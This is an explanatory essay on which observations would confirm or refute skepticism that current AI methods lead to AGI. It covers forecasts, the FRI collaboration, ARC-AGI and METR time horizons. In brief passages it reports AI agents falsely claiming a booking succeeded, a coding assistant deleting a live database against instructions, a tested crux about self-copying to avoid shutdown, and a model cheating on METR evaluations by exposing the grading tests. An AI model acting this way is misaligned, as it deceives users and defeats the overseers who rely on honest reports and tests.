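# Signposts that would confirm or refute skepticism about current AI paradigms

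## What is the dispute about, and what counts as a signpost?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Researchers disagree about whether today's methods lead to it. To build the leading systems, companies train very large neural networks to predict text, train them further by trial and error, and connect them to tools such as a web browser. Skeptics doubt that these methods will produce general, potentially dangerous agents without a basic change. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal instead of giving one answer. Proponents expect the same methods, scaled up and extended, to produce such agents. People on both sides have named observations that would count against their own views, and some have bet money on the outcome.

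In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that more computing power and data would take current models to AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. The figure is hard to use because it may combine different kinds of skepticism. One respondent may expect progress to stall, another may expect plenty of progress in the wrong direction, and a third may think that a single ingredient is missing. It also matters what "current models" covers, because the methods have changed a good deal in a few years.

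### How today's systems are made

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. In pre-training, the network receives a passage of text and predicts the next fragment. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text and other data. The weights come to encode whatever helps the prediction, including grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming it in. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for each prediction.

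The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Sometimes the score reflects human preferences between answers. For the recent "reasoning" models, it comes largely from tasks that software can check, such as math problems with known answers or programming tasks with a set of tests. The model writes out long intermediate reasoning, a program grades the result, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. This works best on tasks with a reliable grader that is easy to run, and several skeptical arguments rest on that limitation.

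Finally, developers wrap the model in software that lets it run code, search the web or operate a computer, and feeds the results back to the model. Repeating this loop lets a text predictor act as an agent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts, notes that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training stages and extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size. So a skeptic who said in 2022 that bigger text predictors would not suffice was talking about something narrower than what companies now sell. Here, "current paradigm" means large networks that learn to predict text and other data, then learn further by reinforcement, often with tools.

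### What skeptics claim

Skeptics claim that this package will not yield general, potentially dangerous agents, however much money and engineering companies add, unless someone fundamentally changes the method. A skeptic can still find the systems useful, expect AGI by another route, and be badly frightened of it. Ruthenis (2025) holds all three views in *A Bear Case*. He expects language models to become part of the economy as tools, expects someone to find a different approach (probably in the 2030s), and thinks that by default everyone dies within a year of its discovery.

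Some skeptics expect progress to level off because they doubt that scaling laws will continue to hold. According to these laws, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and compute (computing resources). In a talk that R&D World reported on in 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, said that such curves are only empirical observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, and that Moore's law ran out. The supply of training data is also a problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, cites an estimate that developers will use up the stock of good public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Whether machine-generated text can replace it is an open question. *From AGI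 to ASI* (2026) takes the middle position that parts of the paradigm seem close to their limits, but that effective compute could in principle still grow by a few orders of magnitude.

Other skeptics accept that progress will continue but doubt that it will produce dependable, general ability. Ruthenis accepts the scaling laws but objects that they track error at predicting text, not usefulness in the world. He expects reinforcement learning to produce tools that are reliable in fixed settings and fail outside them. He thinks a model can solve only the problems whose solutions appear in its training data, and others very close to them. A model could therefore do one task and fail at a similar one that any person who could do the first could also do. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) similarly argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks (standardized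 tests for AI systems) isolate narrow skills, whereas general intelligence means staying flexible and reliable in new situations. This version of skepticism is hard to refute with exams because it is compatible with almost any score.

Other skeptics name a particular ability and say that only a new method will supply it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, holds that models which produce text piece by piece lack a world model, an internal simulation of how situations unfold that an agent could use for planning. He proposes replacing them with a system that learns to predict abstract representations of what it observes instead of the next word. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) focuses on learning from few examples. It argues that people form compact abstractions, while language models store a vast stock of special cases and need far more data. Sarma and colleagues describe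 a stronger view, that current systems also cannot invent the design that would fix them. If that is true, language models could not find whatever is missing by automating AI research, as many proponents are counting on them to do.

One person can hold all three views, as Ruthenis more or less does, but they need to be separated because different evidence would refute each one. A steady rise in exam scores, for example, counts against a levelling-off. It is very weak evidence against the prediction of unreliable or narrow systems, and it is relevant to the claim of a missing ability only if the exam measures that ability.

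### What proponents claim

Sarma and colleagues call the opposing position "continuation and sufficiency", and it depends on both claims. Continuation means that added compute and data keep improving the models. Sufficiency means that what the models learn is general enough to lead to AGI, given tools, written-out reasoning and incremental design improvements. Smooth scaling curves are good evidence for continuation but much weaker evidence for sufficiency, which most of the argument is now about.

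Many proponents base their case on trends and a feedback loop. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists the models' remaining weaknesses (confusion, poor agency, weak awareness of their own situation, made-up facts) and treats them as shrinking at a partly measurable rate. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, will begin within two to ten years. The weak point is extrapolation, because the argument assumes that measured trends carry over to things nobody has measured. Astral Codex Ten also concedes that the speed of the loop is largely guesswork.

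Proponents also disagree about what counts as AGI. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, told an interviewer that AGI would come within a couple of years and would still be "jagged", superhuman at some things and poor at others, but with a high minimum level of performance on almost any intellectual task done on a computer. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses a more demanding definition of "strong AGI", systems that learn, adapt, generalize, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Three *AI 2027* authors wrote the essay with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Brockman's prediction could come true while strong AGI, as the essay defines it, was still far off.

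The boundary between the camps is also blurry because proponents allow for incremental changes in design, and Ruthenis says the "different approach" he is waiting for might be a slight tweak to the language-model architecture. If a language model with some new kind of memory turned out to be AGI in 2031, each side could claim it had been right. Observations can settle what systems are able to do and by when, but they couldn't settle which side was right in that case.

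### Why the answer matters for risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Such scenarios require capable agents. If proponents are right, those agents will be developed directly from today's commercial AI products, time is short, and safety research on present models has a fair chance of applying to them. If skeptics are right, there is probably more time, but the dangerous system may use a method that nobody has prepared safeguards for.

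Governments face what the report calls an evidence dilemma. Acting early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Agreeing in advance on what would count as evidence shortens the wait. Skepticism is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can use even a narrow, unreliable system to look for software vulnerabilities.

### What makes a signpost usable

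A signpost is an observation that someone has said should raise or lower confidence in the skeptics' view. The claim that "language models will never show real understanding" is a poor source of signposts, because the two sides can interpret the same output differently. If a model solves a problem that nobody expected it to solve, a proponent can call this understanding and a skeptic can call it a better approximation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues explain that this disagreement can go on forever because quite different processes can produce the same behavior. They recall an experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds could do this even with photographs they had never seen, but that does not show that pigeons reason abstractly. The point is sound as psychology, but applied strictly it means that no performance could ever count as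 evidence of understanding. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also name reliability and generality as marks of intelligence, and both can be tested.

A usable signpost has a task, a threshold, a date and a judge. The Asterisk essay's example, asking an AI system to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, specifies only the task. A usable version might require the system to book the right ticket in 99 of 100 attempts by the end of 2029, with no human help and no false report of success, as judged from the logs by a referee both sides accept. Written down, these requirements become the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the outcome of a bet or forecasting question.

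If a prediction has no threshold, a proponent will point to one good run and a skeptic to one bad one. If it has no date, it can be confirmed but never refuted, because its supporters can always say it hasn't happened yet. Someone also has to judge unclear cases, such as a system that books the right flight after a person has helped it past a login page.

Published signposts are often incomplete. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers reconsider long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. This signpost includes a number, but someone would still have to decide how to count research and what "substantially" means. For the central dispute, they would watch whether models from training runs of $10 billion or more perform robustly on unfamiliar reasoning, causal questions and long tasks. They set no threshold for "robustly", and they admit that telling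 genuine generalization from sophisticated interpolation is an unsolved problem.

Precise signposts can also mislead. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that tasks that are easy to specify and grade automatically are also easy to optimize for, so a benchmark can overstate what a system does in ordinary use. A benchmark can also understate this, because testers often use small budgets and short tasks. The paper proposes giving systems long, messy, real-world tasks and having people study a few runs closely. These tasks are closer to what the dispute is about, but they don't provide a threshold that can be stated as a percentage. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* adds that companies choose when to announce scores, so a capability may exist for some time before outsiders can see it.

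A signpost can also come too late to help. When Ruthenis listed what would change his mind, one commenter objected that the list amounted to waiting for AGI itself. Another defended him, arguing that a careful skeptic sets the bar high because people had said chess and the Turing test required general intelligence, and narrower systems then mastered chess and passed the Turing test. The defender accepted that with such a high bar, there may be no warning until the last moment.

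### How far one observation should move anyone

Even a well-written signpost may tell the two views apart poorly. The measure for this is the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if proponents are right, divided by how probable it is if skeptics are right. It enters Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives proponents a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks a signpost has a 60% chance of happening by its deadline if proponents are right and a 20% chance if skeptics are. If it happens, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of those chances, which is 3, and gets 3 to 4, or about 43%. If the deadline passes without it, the chances are 40% and 80%, so she multiplies her odds by one half and gets 1 to 8, or about 11%. She can make this second update only if the signpost has a deadline.

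An observation is diagnostic when its probability differs clearly between the two views. If it is equally likely under both, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even an impressive result should not change anyone's relative confidence in them.

The inputs are judgments that people will dispute, but writing them down early still helps. Once a result is known, people can easily convince themselves that their own side expected it. Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, suspects that most people decide what they want to believe and then look for support.

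The probability of a result "if skeptics are right" also depends on which skeptical view is meant. Proponents might have given a 90% chance that scores on professional exams would keep climbing. Someone who expects progress to level off might have said 30%, for a ratio of 3, while someone who expects capable but unreliable systems might also have said 90%, for a ratio of 1. If scores did keep climbing, the reader's 20% would rise to 43% if the only alternative she considered was levelling-off, and would stay at 20% if it was unreliability.

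## What has each side said would change its mind?

Both sides make public forecasts more often than they say publicly what would change their minds, and most of the conditions they do give lack a threshold or a date. The skeptics' conditions are more concrete, perhaps because it is easier to describe an ability that AI lacks than to say when a trend has stopped.

### What skeptics would have to see

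Gary Marcus has the longest list. On 30 December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would manage ten tasks by the end of 2027. A contributor copied the list into gleem's Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Some tasks are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, while others are at the limit of what people can do, such as writing a Pulitzer-caliber book or making a Nobel-caliber discovery. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That seems true of the Nobel-caliber discovery but not of following a film. The distinction also matters for risk, since an agent could be dangerous without being able to write a good screenplay.

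Marcus's other condition is robustness. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance and called the robustness of its new abilities "THE key question". Marcus suspected that it would have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks and do best where software can check the answer. He did not say what success rate would satisfy him.

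Many of Gary Marcus's best-known examples were never meant as conditions for changing his mind. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis used to publish simple questions that language models got wrong. Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more...*, treats these questions as scientific probes of how the models work, not as bets on which the two men's case depends. That is a reasonable way to do science, but a later model can then answer every question correctly without refuting anyone. A prediction without a date is also hard to refute. Marcus noted on his Twitter profile that he had warned in 2022 that scaling would run out. The LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* agrees that it will at some point but adds that it clearly hasn't yet.

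Other skeptics point to sustained autonomy. In the comments under his 2025 essay, Ruthenis and a more optimistic commenter agreed that their real disagreement was about whether models can stay on track through long chains of reasoning on any subject. The commenter thought that models had been improving at this and that training on many varied tasks would carry over to new ones. Ruthenis expected models to have a fixed reach, with each extension requiring steeply more compute, because they had never learned a compact method that works at any length. Success at longer tasks would therefore refute him only if it came without steep increases in compute and extended to fields far from the training tasks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has a similar worry. Hacker News readers discussed his October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel under the heading *It will take a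 decade to work through the issues with agents*. The ten-year estimate is more a forecast than a statement of what would change his mind. Dependable agents in 2028 would show that the estimate was too long, but nothing before 2035 would show that it was too short.

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, in 2019 to test how systems handle problems they have never met. The Decoder reports his argument that scaling up pre-training alone does not produce flexible intelligence, since GPT-4.5, though far larger than its predecessors, scored only about 10% on ARC while people consistently scored above 95%. In spring 2026 his organization, ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. The best models scored below 1%. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases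 test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI. He didn't define "rapid", but he committed in advance to how he would interpret a public score, which few people in this dispute have done.

Yann LeCun's objection that language models lack a world model concerns the same ability, but it is harder to test because it is about how the models work internally. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand and used it to plan its moves. That is a world model in some sense, but a score can't show whether it is the internal simulation LeCun has in mind.

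Patel's own main objection is that models don't learn on the job. A human assistant who books travel for the same person gets better at it, and the improvement lasts. One reader of the Asterisk essay came close to turning this into a signpost by asking Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it extremely unlikely that an AI system would handle complex travel bookings after seeing 10 examples instead of 10,000. The number of examples could be checked, but the reader gave no deadline.

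Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on deployment than on laboratory demonstrations. They regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together, and think that building it will require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of development. In the Asterisk essay they accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their "normal technology" view has failed or is no longer useful. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Both are clear tests of their view, but neither would give early warning that it was wrong.

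They have also named one earlier warning sign. They think that AI systems improving AI systems will run into bottlenecks outside the software, and they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. It is less clear what would count as recursive self-improvement. The reader with the travel question also asked the *AI 2027* team about a case in which AI does 60 to 70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027, including debugging and running experiments, while people still supply the hypotheses and the research direction. Research would speed up, but AI would not yet be improving itself without human help. The essay has no rule for that case, which may be the one that matters most in the next few years.

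The remaining conditions concern discovery. They include Marcus's Nobel-caliber task and a forecast shared by both camps in the Asterisk essay that AI systems will not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. If AI systems can do so by then, everyone who signed the forecast will have been too cautious, though the result would count more heavily against the slower view.

### What would lengthen proponents' forecasts

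Proponents mostly state their conditions as dates. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively as their median years for strong AGI, meaning the years by which they considered it as likely as not to arrive. They also thought it more likely than not that companies would automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. They expected developers to fix flaws such as agents getting sidetracked while booking a flight and then lying about having booked it, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. If agents still do this in 2036, the three will have been wrong about something central, but that test comes a decade after the forecast.

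Their reasoning does imply some faster tests. They treat RE-Bench and HCAST, two collections of software and AI research tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, so a stall on such tasks should lengthen their forecasts, though they don't say how long it would have to last. Other possible tests are whether time horizons stop growing, whether AI help with coding fails to make the next model arrive any sooner, and whether customers stop spending more. Any of these could provide evidence against proponents' views within a year or two if they said beforehand how large a shortfall would change their forecasts, and by how much.

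Brundage's bet is unusual because he took the optimistic side of a question with a fixed end date. Losing would still be weak evidence about AGI, because some of the tasks are so demanding.

### Two attempts to find the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to find conditions that would change the minds of both sides. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked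 for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The discussion barely changed either group's estimates of AI risk. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall was unrelated to the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the estimates changed so little, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

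One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would influence their views. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without one. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would shrink the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

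Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question for each camp. A concerned participant starts at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance. If it happens, she drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she rises to 29.7%. A skeptic starts at 1% and gives some alarming event a 20% chance. If it happens, she rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she drops to 0.41%. Even when the alarming event more than triples the skeptic's estimate, it remains far below the other camp's.

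The most informative questions for the concerned participants were about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as intended, while those for the skeptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them. Both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take a respected colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new information, though it could also be deference.

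These findings only partly apply to the dispute about current methods, because FRI's skeptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, not that it would become powerful. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Capability results may therefore have been weak cruxes simply because the groups agreed about long-run capability, and the same results could be much more diagnostic between people who disagree about it. The study also defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented that he thinks extinction is perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The study later passed peer review and appeared in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating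 in AI-risk debates*.

The second attempt dealt with capabilities directly. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop where Kapoor, Larsen, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini and others looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted the joint Asterisk essay from conversations with the two groups of authors, who revised it until it represented their views.

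The two groups agreed on enough that several popular signposts would do little to separate their views, including high benchmark scores and failed flight bookings. Both thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would outscore human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and on all three versions of ARC-AGI. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* group only barely agreed.

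They still disagree about how large the gap is between a benchmark score and usefulness at work, how long the remaining unreliability will last, and whether automated AI research would set off rapid gains or run into a shortage of real-world data. These disagreements are about rates and mechanisms, which yes-or-no questions capture poorly. The authors said they were working together on metrics that would show early which of the two futures was arriving. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has sections on why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find and on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another. FRI similarly found that its skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while its concerned participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one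 arrived.

### Who has changed their mind, and why

Chollet is the clearest case, having changed his view twice. In June 2024 he told Patel that existing methods had plateaued and that he doubted scaled-up language models would solve ARC, though he acknowledged that the question was empirical. In December 2024 o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC within the contest's cost limit. Chollet responded, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison 2024).

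Chollet soon limited this concession. In a January 2025 post that Willison also quotes, he described the first ARC as the simplest possible test of this kind of intelligence. Passing it showed only that a system had some ability to adapt, he said, while systems that failed had almost none. He also attributed the progress to a change of method, "test-time adaptation", in which a system adjusts to a problem while working on it. This is consistent with what he had said about pre-training alone. It gives much less support to anyone who doubts the current paradigm as a whole, because o3 was a language model with more reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use.

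Chollet's second move followed Astra. In a statement that a commenter copied into a Hacker News thread, *GPT-6 Astra*, he said that progress on ARC-AGI-3 had taken six months and was about twice as fast as he had expected. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he brought his forecast for AGI forward. This is how a signpost should work, because he had said what rapid gains would mean before they came and revised his forecast when they did.

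ARC Prize's researchers also gave up a more specific expectation, that even when AI solved the games, it would need many more moves than a person because it would have to explore more. In its most favorable test setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. The researchers disclosed this expectation only after the result, but they had designed the test to score efficiency as well as completion, so there is little reason to doubt that they held it. They still don't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the researchers now want to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

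Marcus has conceded less. In December 2025, he said the problem with language models was that "you can't really align them" (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). Nine months later, he said Astra appeared to be more alignable than earlier systems, though he wasn't sure why. On the larger question, he treats recent successes as support for his own view. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he attributes the success of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code not to scaling but to its combination of neural networks with classical symbolic programming, an approach he has advocated since at least 2001. He called Astra's symbolic notes "extraordinarily vindicating".

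Marcus has a point about the history, because prominent researchers dismissed hybrids of this kind for years. But his argument makes his skepticism very hard to test. If any system that writes code or keeps symbolic notes counts as a departure from language models, no success by a modern agent can count against him. Astra is a particularly awkward example, since the testers describe it inventing its notation as it played. OpenAI may have built in something symbolic that outsiders can't see, and Marcus complains that too little is known about how the system works. If OpenAI didn't, a trained network came up with the symbols, which is closer to what proponents predicted.

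People have moved toward longer timelines too. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, their medians were later by two, four and two years, respectively. They attributed the change to events since publication and to improvements in their forecasting model. Changes to a model can shift a forecast a lot without any new observation of AI. One commenter under Ruthenis's essay had changed his view more. In 2022 he couldn't imagine how progress beyond GPT-3.5 would not lead straight to superintelligence, but by 2025 he thought the improvements since then were mostly cosmetic.

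### Events against skeptics, waiting against proponents

A single demonstration can refute the claim that current methods will never produce some ability, but no single day's evidence can refute the claim that they eventually will. Giving a median year for the ability reduces this asymmetry only a little. Suppose the reader from earlier, who gives proponents a 20% chance of being right, expects strong AGI by the end of 2030 with 50% probability if they are right and 5% if skeptics are. If it arrives by then, the likelihood ratio is 10 and she goes from 20% to about 71%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.95, or about 0.53, and she drops only to about 12%. A proponent whose median year passes without AGI therefore loses fairly little credibility and can publish a new median.

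This makes proponents look evasive, though it mostly follows from the kind of claim they are making. They could reduce the problem by committing to intermediate results with dates, as FRI's concerned participants did when they said that several years without a dangerous demonstration would reassure them.

Skeptics' claims can also be hard to refute, because many skeptics are not saying "never". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, said after Astra's result that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test, because of the word "general". If he is right, no single event can refute a skeptic about generality. A single success wouldn't refute Marcus on robustness either, because one correct booking shows that a system can book a flight, but he wants to know how often it books the wrong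 one.

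## Is one success enough, or must a system succeed dependably?

Few travelers would give their credit card to a system that books the right flight one time in ten. Peak performance is the best result a system has reached, perhaps after many attempts or with special preparation. Dependable performance is success nearly every time on ordinary instances of a task, counting every run.

A system can solve far more tasks occasionally than it solves reliably. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), an essay by a METR staff member, counts 19 software tasks in METR's collection that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time but only four (21%) reliably.

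### What each standard can show

A single success refutes a claim of impossibility and may also be a sign of more to come. Reinforcement learning gets little training signal from a model that always fails, but much more once the model succeeds one time in twenty. So where software can grade the work, rare success is a reasonable hint of frequent success later.

Peak performance is also the right standard for some claims about danger. If an attacker's system breaks into a certain kind of server on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one break-in over 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This strategy works only if attempts take little time and money, failures have no consequences, and the attacker can recognize success. The same standard suits discovery, because a correct proof is worth having however many wrong ones came first. But someone has to identify the correct proof,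 and a mathematician who reads 500 wrong ones to find it deserves part of the credit.

To replace workers, AI must perform dependably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. Someone checks an assistant's work, and its usefulness depends on how long checking takes. If a programmer can check a four-hour job in ten minutes and redo it when it is wrong, a system that succeeds half the time saves her nearly two hours per job on average. If checking takes as long as doing the job, she loses time by using the system.

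Some dangers also require a system that succeeds dependably. If an agent acting alone must get 20 steps right in a row, with a 95% chance of success at each step and no chance to recover, it succeeds 36% of the time. Agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the real figure might be much higher. Unreliable agents can also do harm without any plan. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

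A fair standard has to allow for human error. Epoch AI notes that people score only about 73% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take them a median of about 112 seconds. A skeptic who demands 99% on OSWorld is holding AI to a higher standard than people meet.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to combine success rate and task length in a single measure. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

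METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their times on the attempts that succeeded. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, which a program grades. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

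log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means its success falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work, since agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. It also does not measure the agent's best result. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes it as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", which sounds like peak performance, but the same page then explains the curve correctly.

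On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points fix the whole curve. The first is about 10.7 times as long as the second, or 3.42 doublings, while the odds of success go from 4 to 1 down to even. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds by a third (β is about 0.41). Continuing along the curve gives:

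| Success rate | Odds of success | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 min |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 7 min |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | about 2 min |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 7 seconds |

The last row is not reliable evidence, although it would strongly support a skeptic's case. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks would distort it. If a faulty grader rejects every correct answer on one task in 50, even a perfect system scores only 98%.

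The curve may also have the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. The line from 27 minutes down to 7 seconds passes through that range, so the true 99% horizon could be much longer than 7 seconds, but METR's data aren't enough to determine how much longer.

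Even the 50% figure is rough. METR's (2026) note on the method's limits put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and the note's author did not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could move the result noticeably. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

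### Is 50% too low a bar?

Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success threshold, and he is clearly right when the claim is about replacing workers. An employee who got half her assignments wrong would soon lose her job. A chart that uses this threshold can also show large gains before systems can do any of the tasks dependably.

Proponents reply that 80% horizons have also been growing fast. METR says that the two trends are very similar and expects the same at higher success rates. But they can diverge over short periods. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20, and its 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes. Three months later, Opus 4.5 had more than doubled the 50% horizon but added only two minutes to the 80% horizon. Someone looking only at the data up to that point could have concluded that peak performance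 was growing much faster than dependability.

Naam's critique of METR's chart, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. That is about nine times Opus 4.5's figure, though METR changed its task suite between the two measurements.

The reply is still weaker than it looks, because METR calculates both of a system's horizons from one curve. METR's main method gives each AI system its own slope, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all systems predicted held-out results better on all but one of 12 measures. With a single slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must grow at the same rate and the 80% horizon adds no information. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, claims that METR's 80% horizons are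 off by an order of magnitude. It also finds that four different growth curves fit the data equally well but give diverging forecasts.

So the 80% figures are decent evidence that progress isn't confined to lucky runs. They are little evidence of whether systems are nearly reliable enough for an employer to stop checking their work, since a system with an 80% success rate still fails one task in five.

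### When the scoring rule decides the result

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much can depend on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness (the software that manages a model's tools and attempts). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, code that the model hid in its intermediate submissions revealed the tests METR would use to grade it.

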